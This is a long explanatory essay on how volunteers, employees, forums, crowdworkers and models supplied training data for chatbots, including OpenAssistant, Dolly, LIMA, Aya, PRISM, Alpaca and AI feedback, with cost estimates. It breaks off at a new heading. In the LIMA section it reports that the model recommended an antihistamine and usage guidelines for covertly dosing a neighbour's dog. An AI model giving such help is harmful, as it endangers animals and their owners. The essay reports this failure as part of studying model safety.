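Meta paid vendors to find people who would write and compare answers for Llama 2. Most researchers who wanted to build an open chatbot in 2023 couldn't afford that, and large companies kept much of their human data private. Some groups asked volunteers to write the data, and one company held a contest among its own staff. Others reused forum posts or paid many people for about an hour each.

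### Volunteers and conversation trees

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build a chatbot and an open dataset to train it. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed to the dataset, which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Software wrote 8,576 of the messages, and volunteers wrote the rest.

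The volunteers worked on conversation trees. One person wrote an opening request, such as the question about the barking dog. Two others each replied as the assistant, someone else answered one of those replies as the user, and further messages extended the tree. Any path down the tree is a complete conversation that a model can imitate, and two replies to the same message can be ranked against each other. A finished tree had about eight messages on average. Each task covered a single message, so a volunteer could leave after five minutes without disrupting anyone else's work.

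Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, but a small number of enthusiasts did much of the work. Köpf and colleagues warn that the enthusiasts' interests and values are probably over-represented.

People could also choose their tasks, and they wrote far more opening requests than the project could use. The site picked requests by lottery, and 52,159 of them, about a third of all the messages, still had no reply when the researchers released the data. Replying as the assistant took more effort and often some research, so it earned more points on the site's leaderboards. Many volunteers said they enjoyed this task most.

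OpenAssistant's labour was free, which made it easier to have several people check the same item. It asked for three reviews of each reply and three rankings of each set of replies, whereas OpenAI had usually paid one annotator per ranking. OpenAssistant merged the rankings with a voting method that settles the pairs with the largest majorities first. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the method first puts A and B above C, because everyone agrees on that, and then puts A above B.

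Points also gave people a reason to cheat, such as by pasting in answers from ChatGPT. Moderators searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned users they caught cheating this way. They also kept a "Trollboard" of the users who attracted the most complaints, which helped a few moderators watch thousands of contributors. In a sample of 74,781 messages, moderation had removed 3,422, or 4.6%. An automatic detector scored the deleted messages as more toxic than the rest, but still low on average. Many were probably deleted for other reasons, such as factual errors, bad grammar or being a reply to a deleted message.

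A survey on OpenAssistant's chat server drew 270 responses. The respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. About 96% were glad to have taken part, although 41% found the tasks repetitive. The survey covered only 2% of contributors and probably missed those who had lost interest. English and Spanish dominate the dataset. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community.

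To economise, OpenAssistant's researchers trained their reward models on rankings that volunteers were already making of each other's replies to catch spam and poor work. But these rankings covered only replies written by people, unlike those of InstructGPT's annotators, who ranked a model's answers and so gave its reward model examples of the mistakes a chatbot makes. Reinforcement learning raised one OpenAssistant model from 979 to 1,068 on a chess-style rating of its answers, but its score on a coding test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspect that the choice of rankings partly explains why their gains were less consistent than OpenAI's.

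### A contest among employees

Databricks, a software company, needed human data because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build a competitor. Databricks had trained the first version of its model Dolly on Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had made with an OpenAI model. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that people most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and that "the answer was unfortunately 'no'."

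Databricks held a contest among its 5,000 employees. According to the company's dataset page, thousands of them wrote more than 15,000 requests and answers, known as Dolly 15k. The contest covered seven types of task from the InstructGPT paper, such as summarising and brainstorming, plus an open category. Wikipedia was the only website employees could consult. Search Engine Journal reports that those who answered an existing question had to rephrase it and choose only questions they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly.

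The Dolly dataset's licence lets anyone use the data commercially, as long as they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. OpenAssistant mixed 14,250 Dolly examples into the training data for one of its models, and the Aya project translated the dataset into 101 languages.

Databricks recruited its employees quickly and could tell them exactly which sources to avoid. But they wrote only in English and sometimes assumed an American reader, as in a question about why the NFL's sport is called football when players mostly use their hands. They also wrote only demonstrations, so a company that wanted to train a reward model would still have needed comparisons from elsewhere.

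### A thousand examples, mostly from forums

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little data a chatbot needs. They trained LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, to imitate just 1,000 answers, without a reward model. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which had already paid to pretrain LLaMA, so only the annotation was cheap.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 |
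| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 |
| Stories from Reddit | 150 |
| An academic collection of tasks, lightly edited | 50 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 |

Three quarters of LIMA's examples came from people who had posted them online for other reasons, and other unpaid people had already sorted good posts from bad. LIMA took only Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, so the 400 it used had received at least 4,000 favourable votes in total. Software then discarded answers that were too short or too long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. Votes were less useful on Reddit, where jokes often got more votes than helpful replies, so the researchers picked those examples by hand.

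Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with five other models on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. With 300 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

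The researchers also wrote 230 of the test requests. They had split into two groups, one to write training requests and one to write test requests, but the groups had talked to each other beforehand. Of 50 test requests they examined closely, 43 resembled a training example in format. LIMA met the requirements of 44 of the 50, and of 16 of 20 requests unlike anything in its training data. The second result isn't much worse, but 20 is a small sample.

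LIMA was weak on safety. Its training set included 13 requests with harmful or malicious content, each paired with a full or partial refusal. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, including only six of the ten with malicious intent, and was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the intent was implicit. When asked for something that would "look natural" to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

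### Few examples, or good pretraining?

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

GPT-4 differs from LIMA in its pretraining as well as its human data, so comparing the two can't test this. A better test is to compare LIMA with the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers. But a machine had written the answers in Alpaca's data, so the result shows that a little good data can produce a better model than a lot of mediocre data, not that more good data wouldn't help.

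LIMA also tested a smaller LLaMA model trained on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data. Its answers didn't improve even when the data grew 16-fold. More varied data did help, and so did filtering out bad answers, which raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale. However, ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness, and all the extra examples came from one source.

The best evidence that LIMA acquired much of its ability in pretraining comes from tests of the model in conversation. It had been trained only on single questions and answers, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model to understand follow-up questions from scratch, so it must already have had most of that ability.

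A preference test may have hidden gaps in LIMA's abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On a school maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. Human crowdworkers could make the same mistake if they didn't check the sums.

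Raghavendra and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough to teach the required layout. Reasoning kept improving beyond that. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the task and the model. If b were 4, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Better pretrained models stayed ahead at every size of dataset, so pretraining mattered here too. The work took place at Scale AI, which sells human data and benefits if developers believe they need more of it, but the accuracy figures come from a standard test with known answers.

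Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the argument by defining its terms. They measure how much has to be added to a pretrained model before it performs a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ.

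The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters, or a prompt, so the definition puts evidence from all three on one scale. The length of the shortest program can't be computed, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers trained the models further, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

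On this account, LIMA's few examples were enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, at least for ordinary requests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but leave out the effort of finding it, so we learn little about labour from their account. Small, carefully chosen datasets often match large, loosely filtered ones, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026). But someone has to choose the examples, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

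### One writer for Zulu

LIMA, Dolly and most of OpenAssistant's data are in a few widely used languages. For the Aya project, Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, spent a year recruiting volunteers who could write in other languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,997 participants in 119 countries, though the companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), gives 110 countries. The volunteers produced 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. Of these, 138,844 were new, and the rest were edited versions of existing examples.

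Translation was cheaper than having people write examples, and the project used it too. It made another 513 million examples in 114 languages, about 2,500 for each human-written one, by translating existing datasets and fitting others into written templates. The translations could go badly wrong. One question in Dolly was whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. The software turned the options into the Spanish for "discouraged" and "tired", so neither was correct. Volunteers could also add things that no English dataset contained. Telugu speakers included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find.

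Volunteers took part out of attachment to their language and community, and some wrote with their grandparents. The number of examples varied widely by language, from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Half the languages had 15 or fewer annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi had one writer each, so a model trained on this data learns one person's idea of a good answer in each of those languages.

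War and unreliable infrastructure also affected the data. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Power cuts ended some people's video meetings. At first, the site required an account on the chat service Discord, which people in some countries couldn't use. Singh and colleagues sent gifts to thank committed volunteers, but couldn't deliver any to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine.

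Participants contributed on an average of five days, so there was little time to train them. One person submitted 3,684 examples in three languages without understanding the format, using part of a passage as the request and the rest as the answer. Halfway through, the organisers introduced a quality score based on other volunteers' reviews and urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, after which answers got longer. Reviewers tended to approve of longer examples, but the correlation was only 0.27, so length was a weak sign of quality.

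### Pricing the unpaid work

At $20 an hour, labour for WebGPT would have cost about $103,000. The table applies the same rate to the unpaid projects. The minutes per item are assumptions.

| Work | Items | Minutes each | Hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, all tasks | 625,000 | 2 | 20,800 | $417,000 |
| Dolly 15k | 15,000 | 10 | 2,500 | $50,000 |
| LIMA, researchers' own answers | 200 | 30 | 100 | $2,000 |
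| Aya, new examples | 138,844 | 10 | 23,100 | $463,000 |
| Aya, edited examples | 65,270 | 5 | 5,400 | $109,000 |

On these assumptions, OpenAssistant used about as much labour as InstructGPT, whose 20,000 hours would cost $400,000 at this rate. OpenAssistant's volunteers covered more languages and checked each other's work more often. They also left 52,000 requests unanswered, a problem OpenAI avoided because it could decide what its annotators did next.

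Even if the true times were half as long, the costs would still be large for a university research group. The table also leaves out the work of the more than 200 people who contributed to OpenAssistant's code, the computing that companies donated to the project, and the time Aya's volunteers spent reviewing. Databricks presumably paid its employees more than $20 an hour. At $50 an hour, Dolly 15k would have cost $125,000 in staff time.

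LIMA's forum posts come to about 460,000 words, which would take only 380 hours to write at 20 words a minute and cost $7,700. Their value came largely from selection, because the researchers could choose from hundreds of thousands of posts that readers and moderators had already judged.

Unpaid work also limits who can take part. Singh and colleagues suggest that the cost of people's time may explain some of the gaps between regions. Aya might well have recruited a second Zulu writer if it had paid $20 an hour.

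### Changing the raters changes the ranking

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each. That comes to £10.50 a person and £15,750 in total. If Prolific kept a quarter of the client's payment, as it did for the hate-speech labels, the bill would have been about £21,000 ($28,000). They collected 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots.

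Each PRISM participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then started conversations on any subject, on something important to them, or on something that people around them disagreed about. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with their favourite. To limit how much participants had to read, the researchers told the chatbots to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. PRISM therefore contains hardly any evidence about what people want from long answers.

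Kirk and colleagues didn't tell raters what made an answer good, because they wanted to record disagreement. They ranked the chatbots by treating each pair of ratings as a match and simulating a random walk between chatbots that usually moves towards the winner. The more time the walk spends at a chatbot, the higher that chatbot ranks.

The ranking of models depended on which participants were included. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only participants in the United States were included. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven among those in Africa. The ranking also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial topics and poorly in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

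Some of these shifts could be due to chance. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models scored so closely that chance could determine which came first. People in different places also ask about different things, which could move a model up or down the ranking even if everyone had the same taste. But people still rated the answers differently when they asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked.

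The researchers then tested what happens when a small group chooses a chatbot for everyone. They let random groups pick the model with the highest average rating, and checked how much other participants liked it. Groups of ten chose badly more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, all-male groups chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white.

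No model was most people's favourite. Even the most popular one in the American sample came first in only 45% of the opening rounds it appeared in, against at most three others.

PRISM found it harder to recruit a representative group of raters than a large one. Prolific could match participants to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity only in Britain and the United States, and it needed at least 300 people for each sample. Elsewhere, PRISM ran 33 separate national studies. All participants had to speak English, and the full group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

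A simple calculation shows why wide coverage gets expensive. If n randomly chosen people say which of two answers they prefer, and opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the result is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

The margin of error is 10 percentage points for 100 people and 5 for 400. At PRISM's rate of £10.50 a person, 400 people cost £4,200 in pay. The 5-point margin applies only to the group as a whole, so comparing 20 countries with that margin for each would take 400 people per country, or 8,000 people and £84,000 in total.

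### Different raters need different answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, Meta's better-funded attempt at the problem. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chose the best of four answers. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If a comparison took four minutes, about the average in PRISM with its survey included, the labour took around 15,600 hours and cost between $440,000 and $1.4 million.

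Before collecting this data, the researchers found that varied raters aren't enough if the answers are all alike. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and asked them to choose among answers written to reflect different values. Opinions varied widely in every country. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

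Suppose a grieving user wants a reply that mentions their faith, but all four answers are secular. The user has to choose one of them, and a model trained on that choice learns nothing about faith. Only 15% of four-answer sets generated in the usual way contained an answer with traditional values.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then used PRISM's requests to train models to favour particular values. Training barely worked with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, but with the varied answers from one model, the trained versions beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that recruiting more kinds of people wouldn't have fixed PRISM's answers, but it doesn't measure how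 satisfied real people would be, because GPT-4o stood in for the raters.

Community Alignment also collected the repeated judgements that InstructGPT lacked. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, giving at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. Researchers can use these to see which requests divide people and by how much. Coverage is still uneven, since only 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators belong to the groups that Meta balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

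## Replacing annotators with models: Self-Instruct, Alpaca and AI feedback

OpenAssistant and Aya avoided paying wages, but each probably needed more than 20,000 hours of people's time. From late 2022, researchers tried to save that time too by having language models write the requests, the answers and the judgements.

### Growing a dataset from 175 tasks

*Self-Instruct* (2022) describes a way to turn a small set of human-written tasks into tens of thousands. The researchers wrote 175 "seed" tasks, each with an instruction and an example answer. They showed a language model a few of these at a time and asked it to invent more. Given one request to plan a meal and another to rewrite an email, the model might produce "Write a polite note to a neighbour whose dog barks at night". The model then answered each new instruction. Software discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones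 and added the rest to the pool of examples for later rounds.

With this method, people write almost none of the requests or demonstrations. They still write the seeds, which matter because the model imitates them. If all 175 seeds had been classification tasks, most of the new tasks would probably have been too. Only 25 were, because the researchers wanted the seeds to cover varied and interesting uses.

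Self-Instruct also checked whether the seeds overlapped with its test instructions. Each seed was paired with the most similar of 252 test instructions modelled on what users want, and the pair was scored with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that accounts for word order and runs from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.34, so the overlap was modest. But the procedure does not check whether the model's answers are true.

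### Alpaca's $600 bill

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built *Alpaca* with a simplified version of Self-Instruct. They gave its 175 seed tasks to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, which generated 52,000 instructions with answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate the answers. The data cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees, and training cost less than $100 for three hours on eight graphics processors.

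Each demonstration therefore cost less than a cent. If people had spent ten minutes writing each one, the work would have taken about 8,700 hours and cost $173,000 at $20 an hour. Stanford got the 175 seeds free from the earlier project. At the same rate and half an hour each, writing them would have cost $1,750, more than three times what OpenAI charged for all 52,000 demonstrations.

Five student researchers from the Alpaca team compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety.

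Alpaca also made things up, apparently more often than text-davinci-003. It gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which is the largest city but hasn't been the capital since 1974. Its answers were short, like those it was trained on. Stanford later took the public demonstration of Alpaca offline because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

Stanford allowed only academic use of Alpaca, for three reasons: LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, the researchers hadn't made Alpaca safe enough for general use, and the data fell under OpenAI's terms. Those terms later led Databricks to have its own employees write Dolly 15k.

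Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied this kind of copying in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowdworkers rated their imitation models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and raters who didn't check facts missed the difference. Alpaca's 90 wins to 89 also came from human ratings, so they are weak evidence that it was as capable as the model it copied.

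### Constitutional AI: a model judges harm

Alpaca replaced human demonstrations, while Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, replaced the human comparisons that taught a chatbot to avoid harm. For its earlier helpful and harmless data, Anthropic had paid people to provoke the model and mark the worse of two replies.

In the new method, researchers first write a short list of principles, for example that an answer shouldn't help anyone do something dangerous. A chatbot already trained to be helpful then answers a harmful request, such as how to sedate a neighbour's dog without the owner noticing. The researchers prompt the chatbot to criticise its answer against one of the principles and then rewrite the answer. They can repeat this with other principles. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produces a second, safer chatbot.

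The second chatbot writes two answers to each harmful request. A model reads both, along with a principle, and gives a probability that each is better. These probabilities replace the human harmlessness labels. Anthropic combined them with human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning as before.

A model produces the harm labels, so nobody has to read pairs of harmful answers to label them. People still write the principles and compare answers for helpfulness, and many of the harmful requests came from Anthropic's earlier red-teamers. Crowdworkers who judged the finished chatbots found the constitutional chatbot less harmful than those trained on human harm labels. It also tended to explain its objections, where earlier versions had been evasive. If Anthropic changes a principle, it can have a model redo the labels without hiring anyone.

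This result doesn't show that the model's labels were better than people's, because the constitutional chatbot had also learned from its own rewritten answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* points out that Anthropic's project didn't directly compare human feedback with AI feedback (comparisons or labels made by a model).

### The same pairs, labelled twice

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a paper from Google, made that comparison. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already compared, from OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and had PaLM 2 compare them again. They trained one reward model on the people's choices and another on PaLM 2's, then used each to train a chatbot.

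To label a pair of summaries, the researchers gave PaLM 2 some instructions, the Reddit post and both summaries, and it generated a short explanation of which summary was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt, and the model assigned a probability to each summary. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results, because the order affected which one the model preferred. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the summary in the same position after the swap in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

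Human raters then judged the trained models' answers.

| Task | What the figure measures | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | How often raters preferred it to the model before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | The same | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Share of answers that raters judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks are within the range of chance, and raters who saw the two models' answers side by side had no clear favourite. The model labels did better on harmlessness. This may be as much because the human labels were weak as because PaLM 2 was strong, since Anthropic's workers had no definition of harm and often had to choose between two bad replies.

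The human labels still contained information that the model's labels lacked. Reward models trained on the human labels predicted people's choices more accurately on all three tasks. For helpful conversation, they were right 76.0% of the time, against 67.8% for those trained on the model's labels. This is partly because the test choices came from the same data as the human training labels. The advantage didn't carry over to the trained chatbots, and training on both sets of summary labels worked no better than training on the human labels alone.

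The researchers also note that PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice on summaries 78% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favours the model because the researchers measured its agreement only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier, whereas the human figures cover pairs of all kinds.

Another version of the method did without comparisons and the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score was the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

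score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time.

People did a lot of the work in these experiments. The researchers used 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task to find the prompts that made PaLM 2 agree most closely with people. Their most detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage much as instructions for human annotators do. At the end, three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

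### Checking the six-cent label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates that a model's label costs about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a person's. The researchers used the 2023 prices of GPT-4, which were $0.03 for every 1,000 tokens it read and $0.06 for every 1,000 it wrote. Each label took 830 tokens of reading and 61 of writing, twice over because of the swapped order:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 = $0.057.

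For the 92,000 comparisons in the Reddit dataset, that comes to about $5,300, against $62,000 for human labels.

The estimate uses GPT-4's price, but PaLM 2 made the labels. It also seems to leave out some of the input tokens. PaLM 2 processed the prompt once to generate an explanation and again, with the explanation added, to produce the label. If a service charged for both passes, each order of the two responses would use about 1,721 input tokens, and the label would cost 11 cents. A human label would then cost six times as much, rather than nearly twelve times.

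The human price of 67 cents looks about right, since Wu and colleagues' 1.8 minutes per comparison would cost 60 cents at $20 an hour. But it covers only one person's opinion and excludes training and any extra pay for experts, so it may understate the cost of human labels.

The researchers also left out the work of setting up the model's labelling, which makes model labels look cheaper than they are. One part of that work is choosing a prompt, and the human labels used for this would cost $2,000 to $2,700 per task at 67 cents each. Each model label saves 61 cents, so the project recovers that cost after about 3,300 to 4,400 labels. The cost would matter little to a laboratory that needs 100,000 labels, but one that needs only 3,000 would save nothing by using the model.

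The amount a model writes before giving a label can affect the cost more than any of this. At the same prices, a model that reasoned for 2,000 tokens instead of 61 would cost 29 cents a label. But model prices have fallen a lot since 2023. The machine-made pairs in *Human or Synthetic?* cost about 2 cents each, against $1.30 for human ones, so the gap has probably widened.

### One run against one worker

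Preferences have no agreed correct answers, so it is hard to tell whether a model that disagrees with an annotator is wrong. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose a task with a clearer standard. In 2023 they had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 pieces of text from 200 scientific abstracts into five classes, such as "method" and "finding". They treated a biomedical expert's labels as the correct answers.

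GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time. The crowd's best result was 81.5%, which required using 20 workers per abstract, removing everyone who performed badly, and applying a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight. A simple majority vote of the whole group was right only 44.2% of the time.

Adding GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But only two of the 16 combinations of interface and voting method beat GPT-4 alone, and adding more workers generally lowered the combined accuracy.

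For this task, crowdworkers were worse value than either GPT-4 or a single good expert. He and colleagues put the cost per abstract at $0.61 for ten runs of GPT-4 and $16.94 for 40 workers. A single run cost 6 cents and a single worker 42 cents, including Amazon's fee, so the worker cost about seven times as much. The expert needed only 96 seconds per abstract, which even at $100 an hour would cost $2.67, less than a third of the $8.47 that 20 crowdworkers cost.

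### Fewer than 20 annotators and 26 million pairs

By 2025, public collections held tens of millions of preference pairs, most of them labelled by models. Researchers at Skywork AI wanted to train reward models on these pairs, but the labels were often wrong, and adding 12 million unchecked pairs had barely helped. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how they divided the checking between people and models.

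In the first stage, language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what the user probably wanted. Annotators used the notes to decide which answer was better. Other models labelled a larger set of pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. Where it made mistakes, they fetched more pairs of the same kind for labelling. They repeated this process for eight rounds, covering up to a million pairs.

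People took no part in the second stage. When the reward model's prediction matched a pair's existing label, the pair usually needed no new label. When the two differed, language models labelled the pair, again guided by human-labelled examples. A second reward model, trained only on labels that people had verified, provided a further check. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human part over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. If they kept up that pace, they labelled between 78,000 and 117,000 pairs. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Labelling all 26 million pairs by hand at the same prices would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million. The true cost of the human work was higher than the estimate, because some annotators were the researchers themselves, who weren't paid for labelling.

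The researchers also offer a sample $50,000 budget for other teams, but it doesn't add up. Half pays for 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each. The other half is supposed to cover both 500,000 guided machine labels at 5 cents each and several million automatic checks at a cent each. The guided labels alone would use up that half, and the automatic checks would add tens of thousands of dollars.

### Where people still did better

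The Skywork researchers tested how much the human labels contributed. Over one round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. A separate test varied what the annotators were given to work from.

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
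|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The models' notes as well | 1.1 |
| Notes, search engines and chatbots | 3.2 |

Annotators working without help, as InstructGPT's mostly did, improved the data only slightly. Most of the gain came from people with good notes and tools, who looked up facts, had a chatbot run code, and made the final decision themselves.

The researchers also compared several ways of labelling against their verified labels. Models alone matched these labels 75% of the time on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without chatbots matched them 81% and 76% of the time. Models guided by human labels and similar examples did best, at 93% and 84%. The test favours the guided models, because people using chatbots had made the verified labels. But this advantage doesn't obviously explain why unaided people beat unaided models by 13 points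 on subjective questions and only 6 on objective ones. Dai and colleagues had found a similar weakness on preferences when they compared GPT-4o with human workers.

These results depend on which models did the judging. The researchers couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on so much data, and today's models are much better. For Reddit summaries, *Human or Synthetic?* found that machine-made preferences beat human ones outright, although a language model judged the comparison.

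People can also help choose between human and machine writing. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, paid online workers to answer 1,000 of Alpaca's instructions, with only one to two minutes for each. The researchers split the answers in half, trained a model on each half, and had it answer the instructions in the other half. Workers then spent up to a minute comparing each machine answer with the human one. A machine answer they confidently preferred could replace the human one in the training data, up to 10% per round. For example, one worker had described a "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine learning method.

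In both rounds, for more than 20% of the instructions, workers were at least moderately confident that the machine's answer was better. Training on the improved answers worked better than the usual approach of training directly on workers' preferences. GPT-4o scored the results, and the time limit made the human answers worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about careful writers.

The comparisons were necessary, though, even with an unreliable judge. In parallel experiments with small models in place of the workers, Ye and colleagues replaced answers without having a judge pick the better one, and performance fell on every task.

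Writing answers to all 1,000 instructions took about 25 hours, at a minute and a half per answer. Each round of comparisons took about 12.5 hours, at 45 seconds per comparison. A project that starts with mediocre demonstrations can therefore check them all in about half the time it took to write them.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Workers paid to annotate data can profit by secretly having a model do the work. In a study by He and colleagues, each worker earned about 30 cents per abstract, while a GPT-4 run cost 6 cents. A worker who secretly used GPT-4 would have kept most of the money, finished in seconds and been more accurate than nearly everyone else. Few can have done so in the summer of 2023, since most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time.

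The temptation has grown since then. OpenAssistant's moderators caught volunteers pasting in ChatGPT's answers, and Cox reported in 2026 that several people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. We can't tell from these cases how common the practice is, because people who hide it well aren't counted.

Employers have differed on whether annotators may use chatbots. Ye and colleagues told workers not to use Google or ChatGPT, and added easy questions to catch people who weren't paying attention. A worker with a chatbot could have passed most of these. The workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's, which suggests that wholesale copying was uncommon, but the researchers didn't measure copying. Skywork let its annotators use chatbots as long as they didn't rely on them entirely and made the final judgement themselves.

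Secret use of a chatbot is worse for the buyer, even when its answers are good. A developer that pays 67 cents for a human label and receives a 6-cent model label has paid about eleven times too much. It may also treat the label as evidence of what people want, which is what preference data is meant to provide.

The usual quality checks don't help much in catching annotators who secretly submit a chatbot's verdicts. Suppose that honest annotators agree with each other, and with a popular chatbot, 73% of the time. If 30% of annotators submit that chatbot's verdicts, both annotators on an item will be doing so 9% of the time, and they will always agree. Overall agreement rises to about 75%, so the data looks slightly better. A check against the employer's own labels wouldn't catch them either if the chatbot agrees with the employer as often as an honest annotator does.

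### Is AI feedback stored human labour?

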